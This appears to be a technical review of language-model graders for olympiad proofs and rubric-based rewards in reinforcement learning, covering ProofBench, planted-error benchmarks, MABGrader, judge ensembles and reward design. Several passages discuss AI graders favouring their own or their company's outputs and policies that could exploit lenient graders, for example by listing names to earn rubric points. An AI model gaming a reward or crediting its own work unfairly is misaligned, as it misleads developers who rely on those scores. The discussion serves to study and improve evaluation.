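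The mix of proofs also affects the results. Ma and colleagues had experts mark 72 proofs by two small models, Qwen3-4B and an eight-billion-parameter model related to DeepSeek-R1. About 70% of these proofs earned 0, and the average mark was 0.85. Their best grader had an average error of 0.431 on them, less than half its error on ProofBench. But a program that gave every proof 0 would have had a QWK of 0 and an average error of 0.85. That error is well below those of o3 with no context (1.764) and GPT-4o with a reference solution and marking scheme (2.458).

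Kendall's tau has a related limitation. It is undefined when all three proofs of a problem have the same mark, so Ma and colleagues leave those problems out of the average. These include any problem on which all three models scored zero, where a grader could still wrongly give one of the proofs credit.

### What the grader needs to see

Early automatic graders gave scores that were far too high. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck et al., 2025) tested three of them on solutions to the 2025 USAMO. Experts gave o3-mini's solutions an average of 0.9 points out of 42. When o3-mini graded the same solutions using a marking scheme and a correct solution, it gave them an average of 19.5.

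By October 2025, Ma and colleagues had much better results. The problems in ProofBench come from six competitions, including the IMO, the USAMO and the Putnam, with one proof of each problem by o3, Gemini-2.5-Pro and DeepSeek-R1. With o3 as the grader, accuracy depended heavily on what it received along with the problem and the proof:

| Context | Average error | Bias | Within one point | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
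| None | 1.680 | +0.924 | 49.5% | 0.435 |
| Reference solution | 1.330 | +0.478 | 65.3% | 0.481 |
| Marking scheme | 1.069 | −0.381 | 72.8% | 0.477 |
| Both | 0.964 | −0.008 | 76.5% | 0.502 |

The marking scheme did most of the work, partly because the experts had used the same schemes.

Even with both, o3 came within one point of the experts' marks 76.5% of the time, while the experts came within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. The two figures cover different sets of proofs, so they are only roughly comparable. The true gap may be larger, because two experts had already discussed and corrected many of the marks that o3 had to match.

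The choice of model mattered more than the context. GPT-4o with a marking scheme had an average error of 1.827, worse than o3 without any added context. Adding the reference solution to the marking scheme reduced the average error only for o3. The other five models tested did slightly or much worse with both.

The graders' biases may explain this. Adding the reference solution made all six graders more generous, by 0.3 to 0.8 points. With only a marking scheme, o3 had been too harsh, so this brought its bias almost exactly to zero. GPT-5 went from slightly too harsh to slightly too generous, and the other four were already too generous. The −0.008 is therefore partly a lucky cancellation, and developers can't count on the same result if they use the setup with another model.

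Ma and colleagues also tested a flexible prompt, which let the grader give equal credit for valid alternative methods, and a strict one, which required it to follow the scheme literally and penalise deviations. The flexible prompt worked better for o3, while the strict one reduced the average error of Gemini-2.5-Pro (from 1.342 to 1.231) and o4-mini (from 1.367 to 1.266).

For training, though, the strict prompt seems to do more harm than good. Most of its benefit came from lowering scores that had been too high on average, which matters little under GRPO. It also lowered tau for all three models, from 0.529 to 0.475 for Gemini.

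### Too much credit for weak proofs

Without context, o3's scores were bunched toward the middle of the scale, because it had trouble telling how much of the problem a partial proof had solved. It overscored weak proofs, those with expert marks of 0 to 2, by an average of 1.7 points. For strong proofs, those with marks of 5 to 7, its scores were 0.8 points lower than with full context.

o3 overscored most on problems it couldn't solve itself. When it graded without context, it gave an average of 1.4 points too many on problems where its own proof had earned at most 2 points. This is a problem for reinforcement learning because the policy produces the most bad proofs on hard problems, where a reliable reward would be most useful.

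Context lowered o3's grade for one of its own proofs of a 2022 Putnam problem (B5) from 7 points to 1. Without context, o3 called the proof essentially correct, but with context it found that a key inequality fails when certain numbers are greater than 1 in absolute value. Ma and colleagues read the 20 proofs on which the grades with and without context differed most, by at least four points. In 80% of them, a sophisticated presentation hid a basic logical error.

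### Do models favour their own proofs?

Since the same three models wrote the proofs and graded them, Ma and colleagues could check whether each was kinder to its own work. This table gives the bias, with full context:

| Grader | Proofs by o3 | Proofs by Gemini-2.5-Pro | Proofs by DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | −0.37 | +0.31 | −0.07 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | −0.09 | +1.42 | +0.45 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +0.23 | +0.96 | +0.99 |

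o3's overall bias is almost zero because it scores its own proofs too low and Gemini's too high. A developer who used o3 to compare the two models would get a score gap that was off by about 0.7 points out of 7.

Gemini overscored its own proofs by 1.42 points, but some of this may be due to the proofs themselves rather than self-preference. The other two graders, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, also graded Gemini's proofs more generously than the rest, by about 0.5 and 0.4 points respectively. Gemini graded its own proofs about 1.2 points more generously than the rest, which leaves roughly 0.8 points for self-preference. DeepSeek-R1 overscored its own proofs by 0.99 points, but this is weak evidence of favouritism because it graded Gemini's proofs almost exactly as generously.

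Each grader also had its largest average error on its own proofs, even o3, which marked them down. Ma and colleagues suspect a bias here too. A simpler explanation for o3 is that it wrote the best proofs overall, and proofs that deserve partial credit are harder to mark than those that deserve none.

Self-preference can extend to models from the same company. Petrov and colleagues found that o4-mini, the most accurate of their early graders, gave solutions by OpenAI models 41.3% more points than expected from how it graded other models' solutions. When a policy starts from the same base model as its grader, as in the RRM experiments, the grader is worth checking for a similar bias.

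### Where ProofGrader goes wrong

Ma and colleagues named their best setup ProofGrader. It gives o3 the reference solution, the marking scheme and the flexible prompt, and takes the median of five gradings. Its average error was 0.926. It graded 10.8% of the proofs more than a point too high and 12.2% more than a point too low. To find out why, the team read 50 solutions on which at least two of the five gradings differed from the expert mark by two points or more.

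Most of the over-crediting involved proofs that looked right from a distance:

- **The proof follows the outline of the marking scheme, but its central claim is false.** In a solution to a 2025 problem from the Asian Pacific Mathematics Olympiad (APMO), o3 rewrote a condition incorrectly and concluded that a whole range of values always satisfied it.
- **The grader treats a fatal error as a missing detail.** DeepSeek-R1 reduced a 2024 APMO problem to the claim that a certain expression is never negative. It can be negative, so the entire reduction fails, but ProofGrader gave partial credit as if only a justification were missing.
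- **The proof uses impressive machinery without checking that it applies.** Gemini built an elaborate argument about heights for a 2023 APMO problem and never showed that the paths in it don't cross.

ProofGrader gave too little credit for different reasons. It sometimes penalized the same mistake twice, by withholding the points for a step and then applying a deduction. It could also reject the rest of a proof because of a small slip. For example, after o3 mislabelled one point in a geometry proof, ProofGrader treated everything that followed as unproven.

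A third cause, more worrying for training, is that a grader can penalize attempts that a solution abandons. DeepSeek-R1 began one solution with wrong equations, started again and reached a valid proof. Human markers graded the final argument, while ProofGrader counted the abandoned attempt and gave a score near zero. Reasoning models often restart, and a reward that penalizes restarting would train them to defend a bad start. Mang and colleagues told their Gemini judge not to count errors that a solution later corrects, but the scoring prompt for the RRM contains no such instruction.

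### Picking the best of sixteen

Agreement measures only indirectly show how useful a grader is, so Ma and colleagues also tested ProofGrader on a practical task. They had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems from 2025, and experts marked all 464. ProofGrader then chose the proof it scored highest for each problem.

| Who chooses | Average expert mark of the chosen proof (out of 7) |
|---|---|
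| An o3 grader that only answers "correct" or "incorrect" | 2.48 |
| ProofGrader | 4.14 |
| The experts' own marks | 4.62 |

ProofGrader closed 78% of the gap between the binary grader and the experts. A binary grader can't choose between two proofs it has marked correct, or find the best of sixteen it has marked incorrect. ProofGrader's finer scale may not explain the whole difference, however, because its score is also the median of five gradings.

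No other method could reach the experts' 4.62, because the same expert marks were used both to choose the proofs and to score them. If an expert marked one of the sixteen proofs a point too high, that proof was more likely to be chosen, and the error then raised the average. ProofGrader may therefore be a little closer to real human performance than it appears in the table.

It also did better than methods that compare proofs in pairs, including a full tournament that needs 120 comparisons for 16 proofs. Singh and colleagues had found the opposite, but their models had no rubric.

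Selection is easier than supplying rewards. It depends only on which proof the grader ranks first, so a grader could misorder the other fifteen and still get full marks on this test, whereas all sixteen scores affect the update in GRPO.

### Planting the errors

While ProofBench contains mistakes that the three models made on their own, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted the mistakes in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*. They took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USAMO, chose a target mark for each new version, and added errors to the steps worth the points to be deducted. The most common errors were logical gaps and misapplied theorems. The resulting test set, Trojan-Bench(H), has 48 solutions, each marked by two experts.

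The experts' marks had a QWK of 0.76. Ospanov and colleagues compare the models' QWK with this figure and with 0.70, a guideline for automated scoring in education. In their main comparison of 14 models, none reached 0.70, even with the reference solution and marking scheme. DeepSeek-V4-Flash came closest, with 0.69 by averaging sixteen gradings. Without either the solution or the scheme, the highest QWK was 0.53. The newest models in the study date from April 2026.

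Problem 6 shows what the graders missed. Cupcakes stand in a circle, and n people each value them differently. Each person can cut the circle into n segments, each worth at least 1 to them. The task is to prove that the cupcakes can be shared so that everyone gets a share worth at least 1 to them. The standard proof links people to the segments they would accept and applies Hall's theorem, which gives a condition for matching everyone to a different segment.

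One planted version links people to single cupcakes instead of segments. Hall's theorem is then no use, because a single cupcake may be worth very little to everyone. The experts gave this solution 0. Without a marking scheme, Kimi-K2.5 called the construction a fundamental misunderstanding and gave an average of 0.69. With the scheme, it gave 7 out of 7 in all sixteen attempts. GPT-5 Mini, with the scheme, gave no points for the construction but gave partial credit for applying Hall's theorem to it.

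A marking scheme divides grading into separate questions, such as whether the solution applies Hall's theorem. A weak grader can answer each one by looking for the right words, without checking whether a mistake in step 1 invalidates step 3. Three of the smaller or weaker graders, Kimi-K2.5, GPT-5 Mini and Qwen3-8B, had a higher QWK without the scheme than with it. Ospanov and colleagues found that larger models such as GPT-5 did take early errors into account when grading later steps.

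This is a reason to doubt the RRM, which is smaller than any of these open models and relies on a rubric. But training may help. Ospanov and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on solutions with errors planted by Claude Opus 4.6. Its QWK on the USAMO problems rose from 0.02 to 0.23, even when they left those problems out of the training data.

### Why planted errors may be harder to catch

The same graders did far better on ProofBench than on the planted errors. With full context but no reasoning phase, the original Qwen3.5-9B had a QWK of 0.70 on ProofBench and 0.02 on the planted errors. Qwen3.5-27B had 0.80 and 0.36.

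Part of the difference arises because errors of the same size lower QWK more when the marks vary less. Calculated from the published figures, the standard deviation of the marks is about 2.9 points on ProofBench and 2.3 on Trojan-Bench(H). But most of the drop reflects larger errors, since the 27-billion-parameter model's QWK on Trojan-Bench(H) would still have been about 0.7 if its errors had been the same size as on ProofBench.

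The most likely reason is that a solution with a planted error is mostly correct. A real failed proof often uses the wrong approach, repeats itself or stops early, so a grader can give it a low mark without finding the exact mistake. When the error is planted, the approach, the notation and most of the sentences match the reference solution, so the grader has to find the one wrong step.

The marking convention may also contribute to the disagreement. Ospanov and colleagues deducted extra points when an error in a fundamental step undermined later ones. They note that the 2026 USAMO marking schemes include such deductions explicitly. If the 2025 schemes left them implicit, a grader that marked each item separately could have followed its instructions and still disagreed with the experts.

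The more relevant test depends on how the grader is used. Early in training, a policy makes natural mistakes, many of them obvious. Later, its solutions may look more like those with planted errors, with most steps correct and a flaw that the grader has failed to penalise.

### How much six problems can show

With 48 solutions, a measured QWK of 0.69 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.8, if QWK behaves roughly like an ordinary correlation. The best model could therefore be above the 0.70 guideline or well below it. The real uncertainty is greater, because the solutions are variations on six originals. Misinterpreting one problem can lead a grader to mark about eight solutions wrongly.

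The models also scored higher on a larger set of solutions in which Claude Opus 4.6 planted the errors. DeepSeek-V3.2 reached 0.77 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 0.75. Their failure to reach 0.70 on the 48 solutions therefore doesn't show a general limit on what the models can do.

The experts' QWK of 0.76 is also odd. Their marks had a correlation of 0.89, almost no average bias and a root mean squared difference of 1.09 points. With marks this varied, those figures should give a QWK of nearly 0.9. Perhaps Ospanov and colleagues averaged the QWK over the six problems, which would lower it because marks vary less within a problem. If so, and if they calculated the models' QWK over all 48 solutions together, the real gap between models and experts is much wider than the reported 0.69 and 0.76 suggest.

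The study can support conclusions about large differences. GPT-4o overscored the planted solutions by about three points on average, and it would still be a poor grader on any other plausible choice of problems. Ranking the top few models, or deciding whether any of them matches an expert, would take many more problems.

### What 98.1% precision means

Some graders only accept a solution or flag it as flawed. Mang and colleagues use Gemini-2.5-Pro this way and report 98.1% precision and 83.2% recall against human verdicts on 859 solutions.

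Precision and recall depend on which verdict counts as positive, and here it is "sound". The last two rows of this table treat "flawed" as positive instead:

| | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted solutions that people also accept (the reported precision) | 462 of 471 | 98.1% |
| Sound solutions that Gemini accepts (the reported recall) | 462 of 555 | 83.2% |
| Flawed solutions that Gemini flags | 295 of 304 | 97.0% |
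| Flagged solutions that people also find flawed | 295 of 388 | 76.0% |

In this sample, 24% of Gemini's flags fell on sound solutions, and that share would grow as a policy improved. If 10% of the solutions were flawed instead of 35%, and Gemini's error rates stayed the same, about 61% of its flags would fall on sound solutions. A measure such as Verified Pass@N, which counts a problem as solved only if the judge accepts the reasoning, would then understate how good the policy had become.

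Some of the 93 solutions that only Gemini flagged may really be flawed. Gemini was instructed to look for "imprecise points" as well as errors, so it may have applied a stricter standard, and it may have found flaws that people missed. Mang and colleagues give no rate of agreement between their annotators, so we can't tell how many of the disputes are due to Gemini's mistakes. An easy way to find out would be to have two more experts mark those 93 solutions without seeing either verdict.

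The disagreements also cluster by problem. The outcome-trained model's 403 solutions cover 121 problems, and Gemini agreed with the annotators on 88% of the solutions. If the disagreements were spread at random, Gemini and the annotators would agree on every solution for about 65% of the problems, but they did so for 76%. The rubric-trained model's solutions show the same pattern. Some problems evidently cause repeated disagreement, so the 859 solutions provide less evidence than 859 independent ones would.

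When comparing the two training methods, it matters most that the judge grades both models' solutions alike. It wrongly flagged 17% of the sound solutions from the rubric-trained model and 16% of those from the outcome-trained model. It missed 1 of 153 flawed solutions from the rubric-trained model and 8 of 152 from the outcome-trained model. Any bias in the judge would slightly favour the outcome-trained model, so it can't explain an advantage for rubric rewards.

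## Repeating and combining gradings

Grading each solution several times and combining the scores can make a grader more reliable, but how much this helps depends on why the scores are wrong. Suppose a proof deserves a 3, and a grader gives it 4, 5 or 6 on different runs, with an average of 5. Combining more runs reduces the random variation and brings the result closer to 5, which is still two points too high.

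### How much of the error is random

Even recent models' grades vary from run to run. For *RAR²*, a team at Tencent had three models from 2026 each grade the same 100 answers to finance and law questions four times. GPT-6 Astra gave the same total all four times for 76% of the answers, Claude Opus 5 for 62% and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash for 40%.

Ma and colleagues measured what repetition gains on proofs. They ran o3 five times on ProofBench, with the reference solution and marking scheme, and combined the scores in three ways:

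| Score used | Average error | Root mean squared error | Within one point | Rank agreement | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single run (average of the five) | 0.981 | 1.265 | 75.5% | 0.509 | +0.018 |
| Mean | 0.940 | 1.169 | 69.7% | 0.578 | +0.018 |
| Median | 0.926 | 1.185 | 77.7% | 0.540 | +0.008 |
| Most common score | 0.926 | 1.186 | 75.6% | 0.523 | +0.004 |

The median, which ProofGrader uses, reduced the average error by about 6%. The squared errors suggest that the gain was small because most of the error was not random. Averaging five independent runs removes four fifths of the random part of the squared error. Here the squared error fell from about 1.60 to 1.37, so the random part was only about 0.29, or 18% of the total. Even an unlimited number of runs would leave a root mean squared error of about 1.14. The remaining error comes from mistakes that o3 makes consistently and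 from errors in the expert marks.

### Mean or median

The mean produces fractions, which explains why it does poorly when scores are checked for being within one point of the expert's mark. If four runs give a proof 4 and one gives it 3, the mean is 3.8 and the median is 4. If the expert gave the proof 5, only the median is within one point. But fractions help to separate proofs. If a second proof gets four 4s and a 5, its mean is 4.2, while its median is also 4. The mean is therefore better for GRPO, which depends on good ordering within each group, and the median is better when the score has to match an expert's whole-number mark.

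The median is also unaffected by a single bad run. With scores of 6, 6, 6, 6 and 0, the median is 6 and the mean is 4.8. However, the outlying run may be the only one that found a fatal error. If each grading has a 30% chance of finding the error, at least three of five runs will find it only 16% of the time, so the median is less likely to reflect the error than a single grading is. The mean falls if any run finds it. DeepSeekMath-V2's labelling procedure goes further by accepting a low score even when only a few confirmed analyses support it.

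Ma and colleagues also had graders build on their own earlier work. In one version, the grader first judged whether the proof was correct and listed its errors, then used the list to choose a mark. This reduced o4-mini's average error from 1.367 to 1.245 but raised o3's from 0.964 to 1.065. In another version, o3 criticised its own grading before giving a final verdict, and its error was 1.058, worse than in an ordinary single run.

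### When every run makes the same mistake

Repeated grading helped Gemini 3 Pro even less on the 48 USAMO solutions with planted errors. Ospanov and colleagues found that its scores were too high by an average of 1.35 points with a single grading and 1.38 points with a majority vote over sixteen. The sixteen gradings agreed on 38 of the 48 solutions, so voting had little variation to remove.

This is partly because Ospanov and colleagues used a temperature of 0.1, which makes a model's choices nearly deterministic. A higher temperature would have given more varied scores, but not necessarily less generous ones.

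Their alternative, MABGrader, gets its variety from the prompts. It makes the model argue for every possible mark and then uses a multi-armed bandit algorithm to decide which arguments to examine more closely. The name comes from a gambler who has to divide a limited number of plays among slot machines with unknown payouts. MABGrader works in four steps:

1. For each mark from 0 to 7, the model writes the strongest defence it can of giving that mark.
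2. The same model then acts as a judge and examines each defence once. It rates the fairness of the mark from 1 to 5, which becomes a reward from 0 to 1.
3. The algorithm chooses which defence to examine again, until the judge has made 16 examinations in total.
4. The mark with the highest average reward wins. If there is a tie, the lower mark wins.

In step 3, the algorithm picks the mark g with the highest value of

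average reward of g + c × √(2 ln t / N_g)

Here t is the current round, N_g is how many times the judge has examined the defence of g, and c controls how much the algorithm explores. Ospanov and colleagues set c to 0.25. The first term favours defences that have done well, and the second favours those that the judge has rarely examined.

Suppose the defence of 5 earns a reward of 1 in its first examination, the defence of 7 earns 0.75, and all the others earn less. The ninth examination goes to the defence of 5. If it earns only 0.5 this time, its average drops to 0.75, the same as for the defence of 7. But the judge has examined the defence of 7 only once, so that defence has the higher total, 1.29 compared with 1.13, and gets the tenth examination.

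This approach helped MABGrader give the flawed cupcake solution 0, the same score the experts had given it. Gemini's sixteen ordinary gradings averaged 5.25, because Gemini took points off for the wrong construction but still gave credit for the steps that relied on it. The argument in the defence of 0 was that those steps were worthless too. The defence of 6 depended on the claim that the student corrected the construction along the way, which the solution didn't support.

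### Which models gained

Ospanov and colleagues compared MABGrader with a majority vote over sixteen gradings that used ProofGrader's prompt. In this table, the first number in each pair is for the vote and the second is for MABGrader. The last column shows what the vote's error would be after subtracting its average bias:

| Model | QWK | Bias | Root mean squared error | Vote's error without its bias |
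|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.66 → 0.66 | −0.71 → −0.60 | 2.14 → 2.06 | 2.02 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.46 → 0.63 | +1.33 → +0.34 | 2.41 → 1.96 | 2.01 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.41 → 0.57 | +1.89 → −0.98 | 2.99 → 2.15 | 2.32 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.27 → 0.35 | +2.21 → +0.20 | 2.84 → 2.65 | 1.78 |

The reported gain of 26.4% in QWK is the average of the four models' percentage gains. The three models that gained had all graded too generously. DeepSeek-V4-Flash already graded too strictly, and its QWK didn't change.

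Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from lower marks. Subtracting the average bias would have reduced the error about as much for DeepSeek and Gemini, and far more for Kimi. This comparison favors subtraction, because the bias was measured on the same 48 solutions. Unlike subtraction, MABGrader needs no expert marks, although it needs a reference solution and a marking scheme. It also did more than shift Gemini's scores by a constant amount, since their correlation with the expert marks rose from 0.52 to 0.63.

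The tie rule contributes to the strictness. For a solution to Problem 5 that deserved a 5, all sixteen ordinary gradings by Gemini gave a 7, and one of them dismissed an algebraic error as a copying slip. The judge gave full reward to the defences of both the 5 and the 7, so only the tie rule selected the 5. This rule suits a test set full of planted errors, but it could penalise sound solutions if a policy made fewer mistakes.

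The defences seem to matter more than the bandit algorithm. When Qwen3.5-27B examined all eight defences five times each, its QWK was 0.56. With the bandit, QWK was 0.57, so the algorithm's main benefit is reducing the number of examinations from 40 to 16.

### How much the judge matters

Using several models could remove errors that one model always makes, but only if the models make different mistakes. If the errors of N judges all have the same variance and a correlation of ρ with each other, averaging them reduces the variance as much as this many independent judges would:

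N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 among Qwen3 judges picking the better of two answers, and 0.66 to 0.71 among MiniMax judges. Nine judges are equivalent to about 1.05 independent ones at a correlation of 0.95, and to 1.4 at 0.68. Mixing model families didn't make the errors independent when the judges shared a prompt. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that the best single judge beat the whole panel, because the votes of weaker judges with similar errors diluted its signal. It contrasts this with a 2024 study in which a panel of small, varied models beat one large judge on six datasets. *CARE* (2026) tries to correct for shared errors by modelling hidden factors that sway all the judges, such as a preference for long answers.

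All of these studies test judges on fixed answers. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) tested how the choice of judge affects training. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on medical questions with five different judges and the same rubrics. They tested the resulting models on the English part of HealthBench, a set of health conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The scores ranged from 0.296 with Gemini-2.5-flash-lite as the judge to 0.339 with GPT-4o-mini. The untrained model scored 0.257, so the worst judge produced less than half the gain of the best. The choice of judge also affected the length of the answers.

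The best judge for one subject may be a poor choice for another. The policy trained with DeepSeek-V3.1 as judge came second on HealthBench, with 0.338, but last on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where scores ranged from 0.345 to 0.406. GPT-4o-mini's lead on HealthBench is doubtful because it also graded the test answers. When GLM-5.3-Flash graded the same answers, the GPT-4o-mini policy's score fell to 0.308, while the DeepSeek-V3.1 policy's score fell only to 0.332.

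### Weighting judges by confidence

Liu and colleagues' method, RaRE, combines two judges. Each judge gives a rating from 1 to 5 without writing an analysis, and RaRE reads the probability that the judge assigned to each rating. It uses these probabilities to calculate each judge's expected rating, variance, and confidence, which is 1/(1 + variance). The reward is the average of the expected ratings, weighted by confidence and divided by 5.

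Suppose one judge is fairly sure of its rating and the other is torn between the two extremes:

| | Judge one | Judge two |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 0.1 on 3, 0.6 on 4, 0.3 on 5 | 0.5 on 1, 0.5 on 5 |
| Expected rating | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Variance | 0.36 | 4.0 |
| Confidence | 0.74 | 0.20 |

The weighted average is (0.74 × 4.2 + 0.20 × 3.0) / 0.94, or about 3.94, which gives a reward of 0.79. A plain average would give 0.72.

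RaRE also excludes rollouts on which the judges disagree strongly. It divides the gap between their ratings by 4, the largest possible gap, and excludes the rollout if the result exceeds a threshold (0.30 for the medical questions). In the example, the result is 1.2/4 = 0.30, which does not exceed the threshold, so the rollout stays in. An excluded rollout gets the average reward of the remaining rollouts in its group, which makes its advantage zero.

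Confidence weighting would be harder to use with the RRM, which writes an analysis before its score. The analysis probably determines the score, so the probabilities may be concentrated on one score even if another run would give a different one. Repeated gradings would better measure the model's uncertainty.

### Did combining judges help?

| Reward in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite alone | 0.296 |
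| DeepSeek-V3.1 alone | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 0.339 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average | 0.307 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average, disagreements excluded | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by confidence | 0.330 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted, disagreements excluded (RaRE) | 0.364 |

Plain averaging scored between the two judges, and confidence weighting alone didn't beat the better judge either. The full method beat the better judge, and still did when GLM-5.3-Flash marked the answers (0.355, against 0.332 for the best single judge). The plain average with disagreements excluded lost its lead under GLM, scoring 0.322, below DeepSeek alone. On GPQA Diamond, RaRE scored 0.412 and the best single judge 0.406, which isn't a statistically significant difference.

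The HealthBench gain may also be partly due to chance. On a sample of 1,000 questions, the plain average of Gemini and DeepSeek scored 0.314 with no rollouts excluded, 0.273 with 2%, 0.330 with 5% and 0.301 with 9%. It is hard to see why excluding 2% would lower the score and excluding 5% would raise it, unless training runs vary a lot. Liu and colleagues trained five times per setting for GPQA Diamond, but their confidence intervals for HealthBench account only for the choice of questions. Repeating the HealthBench training runs would show how much of the gain is real.

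Excluding disagreements can also discard correct criticism. One question asked whether doctors may override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow to her mother. The rubric required the answer to say that they should not, but the policy argued that doing so could be justified. GPT-4o-mini rated the answer 4.99 and DeepSeek rated it 1.96. Weighting by confidence wouldn't have fixed this, because GPT-4o-mini's expected rating of 4.99 implies a confidence of at least 0.96. If the rollout is excluded, the policy is neither rewarded nor penalised for the answer. The same would happen to a mathematical proof with a flaw that only one of the two graders had found.

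In four later runs with GPT-4o-mini and a newer DeepSeek model, RaRE excluded about a quarter of the rollouts, and GPT-4o-mini had given the higher rating in 99.6% of the excluded ones. The disagreements therefore mostly reflected how strictly each judge applied the rubric.

### Dropping unreliable criteria

*RAR²* keeps all the rollouts and removes criteria instead. A judge checks each of 16 answers to a question against the rubric five times, marking every criterion as met or unmet. The method then estimates how much of the variation in each criterion's pass rate comes from real differences between answers.

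Suppose eight answers meet criterion A in all five checks and the other eight never do. For criterion B, eight answers pass three times out of five and eight pass twice. A single check could show an even split for both criteria, but the pass rates for B vary no more than coin tosses would. If φ is the correlation between two checks of the same answer, the share of the variation that reflects real differences after K checks is

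Kφ / (1 + (K − 1)φ)

With five checks, this share reaches one half when φ is 1/6. *RAR²* drops a criterion if the estimated probability that the share reaches one half is below 55%. It always keeps the most heavily weighted criteria and any criterion for which it has too little evidence.

This raised the average score over five test sets in medicine, finance, law and other professional fields from 30.6% to 33.7% for a Qwen3 policy with 4 billion parameters, and from 43.9% to 47.5% for one with 30 billion. The baseline also averaged five checks per criterion, so the gain came from dropping criteria and not from repetition. Dropping the same share of criteria at random lowered the smaller policy's HealthBench score from 46.2% to 43.1%. In blind comparisons on 100 health questions, experts preferred answers from the policy trained with *RAR²* on 72 and the baseline's on 9. On 100 finance and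 law questions, they preferred the *RAR²* policy's answers on 79 and the baseline's on 18.

If the judge misapplies a criterion in the same way every time, the criterion looks reliable and stays in the rubric. The reported agreement with experts seems to rule out most such errors. On finance and law questions, the judge's pass or fail decisions contradicted the experts on 27.8% of all items under the baseline and on 1.8% under *RAR²*. But *RAR²* dropped only about 15% of the items, so dropping them alone can't account for the difference. The expert labels or the judge's decisions must also have differed between the two comparisons.

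### What each method costs

| Method | Model calls per rollout | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| ProofGrader | 5 gradings | Not reported |
| MABGrader | 8 defences and 16 examinations | Not reported |
| RaRE | 2 ratings | $4.46 for 6,400 rollouts, or 0.07 cents each |
| *RAR²* | 5 gradings | 1.6% to 2.9% more training time than a baseline with the same number of gradings |

RaRE took about twice as long as a single judge to score a batch (2.06 seconds versus 1.01) because it called the two judges one after the other. It was still cheaper than using GPT-4o as the only judge, which cost 0.29 cents per rollout and led to a lower HealthBench score (0.335).

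These prices don't apply to grading proofs, because Liu and colleagues' judges read answers of at most 1,024 tokens and returned a single number, while a proof grader usually has to write an analysis. With MABGrader, the RRM's training run would need 2.4 million model calls even at the lower estimate of 100,000 gradings. MABGrader is more practical for marking a test set, or for labelling examples to train a smaller grader, than for scoring every rollout.

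## Using the score as the reward in training

In most training runs the grader reads each rollout once, and its score goes straight into the next update of the policy. With the RRM, the loop runs as follows:

1. The training program draws problems from the roughly 9,000 that have a rubric.
2. The policy writes eight solutions to each problem.
3. The RRM reads the problem, the rubric and one solution, writes its analysis and gives a score from 0 to 10.
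4. The program divides the score by 10 and passes it to PPO, which makes solutions more likely if they scored better than its value network predicted, and less likely if they scored worse.
5. The updated policy writes the next solutions, and the same RRM grades them.

The policy learns only from the score, not from the analysis. The RRM doesn't receive the correct answer, so a wrong answer lowers the score only if the rubric contains the right value or the RRM detects the mistake that led to the wrong one.

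Large runs let the policy keep writing solutions while the grader works in step 4, so it learns from solutions that an older version of itself wrote. Qu and colleagues allowed a lag of at most five updates, and Moshkov and colleagues discarded solutions more than four updates old. Grading took little of either team's hardware. FriendliAI's copy of the QED-Nano model card lists seven servers for writing proofs, four for training and one (8%) for grading. Moshkov and colleagues used 128 for writing, 128 for training and 16 (6%) for grading.

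### Should the right answer still count?

In their main experiment, Mang and colleagues replaced the outcome reward with the rubric score. They also tried a mixture of three quarters rubric score and one quarter outcome reward, but report only its effect on solution length. In that mixture, a right answer adds as much to the reward as three and a third points on the ten-point rubric.

Suppose the policy writes four solutions to a problem. One is sound, one makes a slip at the end and gets the wrong answer, one is a lucky guess and one is hopeless. This table shows the GRPO advantages under five possible rewards:

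| Solution | Rubric score | Answer | Outcome only | Rubric only | ¾ rubric + ¼ outcome | Rubric score if the answer is right, otherwise 0 | Outcome (+1 or −1) plus rubric score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 10 | Right | +1 | +1.24 | +1.40 | +1.65 | +1.26 |
| Late slip | 8 | Wrong | −1 | +0.69 | +0.19 | −0.80 | −0.65 |
| Lucky guess | 3 | Right | +1 | −0.69 | −0.19 | −0.06 | +0.65 |
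| Hopeless | 1 | Wrong | −1 | −1.24 | −1.40 | −0.80 | −1.26 |

The rubric score alone and the three-to-one mixture are the only rewards that rank the late slip above the lucky guess. The last two rewards rank every right answer above every wrong one, as an outcome reward does, and use the rubric only to separate solutions with the same result. They protect the policy from a grader that gives wrong solutions too much credit, but they bring back some of the preference for lucky guesses that rubrics were supposed to remove.

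Several experiments favour withholding the reward when the answer is wrong. *H²R* (2026), which trains models on mathematics with hints, does this however good the reasoning looks. Accuracy was 45.7% with this rule, 41.3% when wrong answers could earn some reward, and 39.1% when the reward was a weighted sum of the answer and reasoning rewards. Without the rule, 34.2% of the wrong solutions received high scores for their reasoning. However, all three accuracies are multiples of 1/46, so the test may have had only 46 problems. If so, the rule led the two alternatives by only two and three problems.

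*G3PO* (2026) combined an outcome reward with a process reward model's score while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Under GRPO, the sum of the two beat both rewards used alone on only one benchmark, the easiest. Ranking solutions first by outcome reward and then by process score improved results on every benchmark. *VeriGate* (2026) also found that a fixed-weight sum did worse than a rule that kept the two signals separate. For questions about long documents, *LongTraceRL* (2026) gives rubric credit only to responses with correct answers, because its rubric counts the names a response mentions and a policy could otherwise earn points by listing them.

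None of these graders works like the RRM. Checking the answer first makes sense when a grader counts names or rewards fluent structure, because a response can score well without solving the problem. But when a grader can distinguish a late slip from a hopeless attempt, checking the answer first discards useful information. Accuracy results for Mang and colleagues' mixture would have been useful here, but they are missing.

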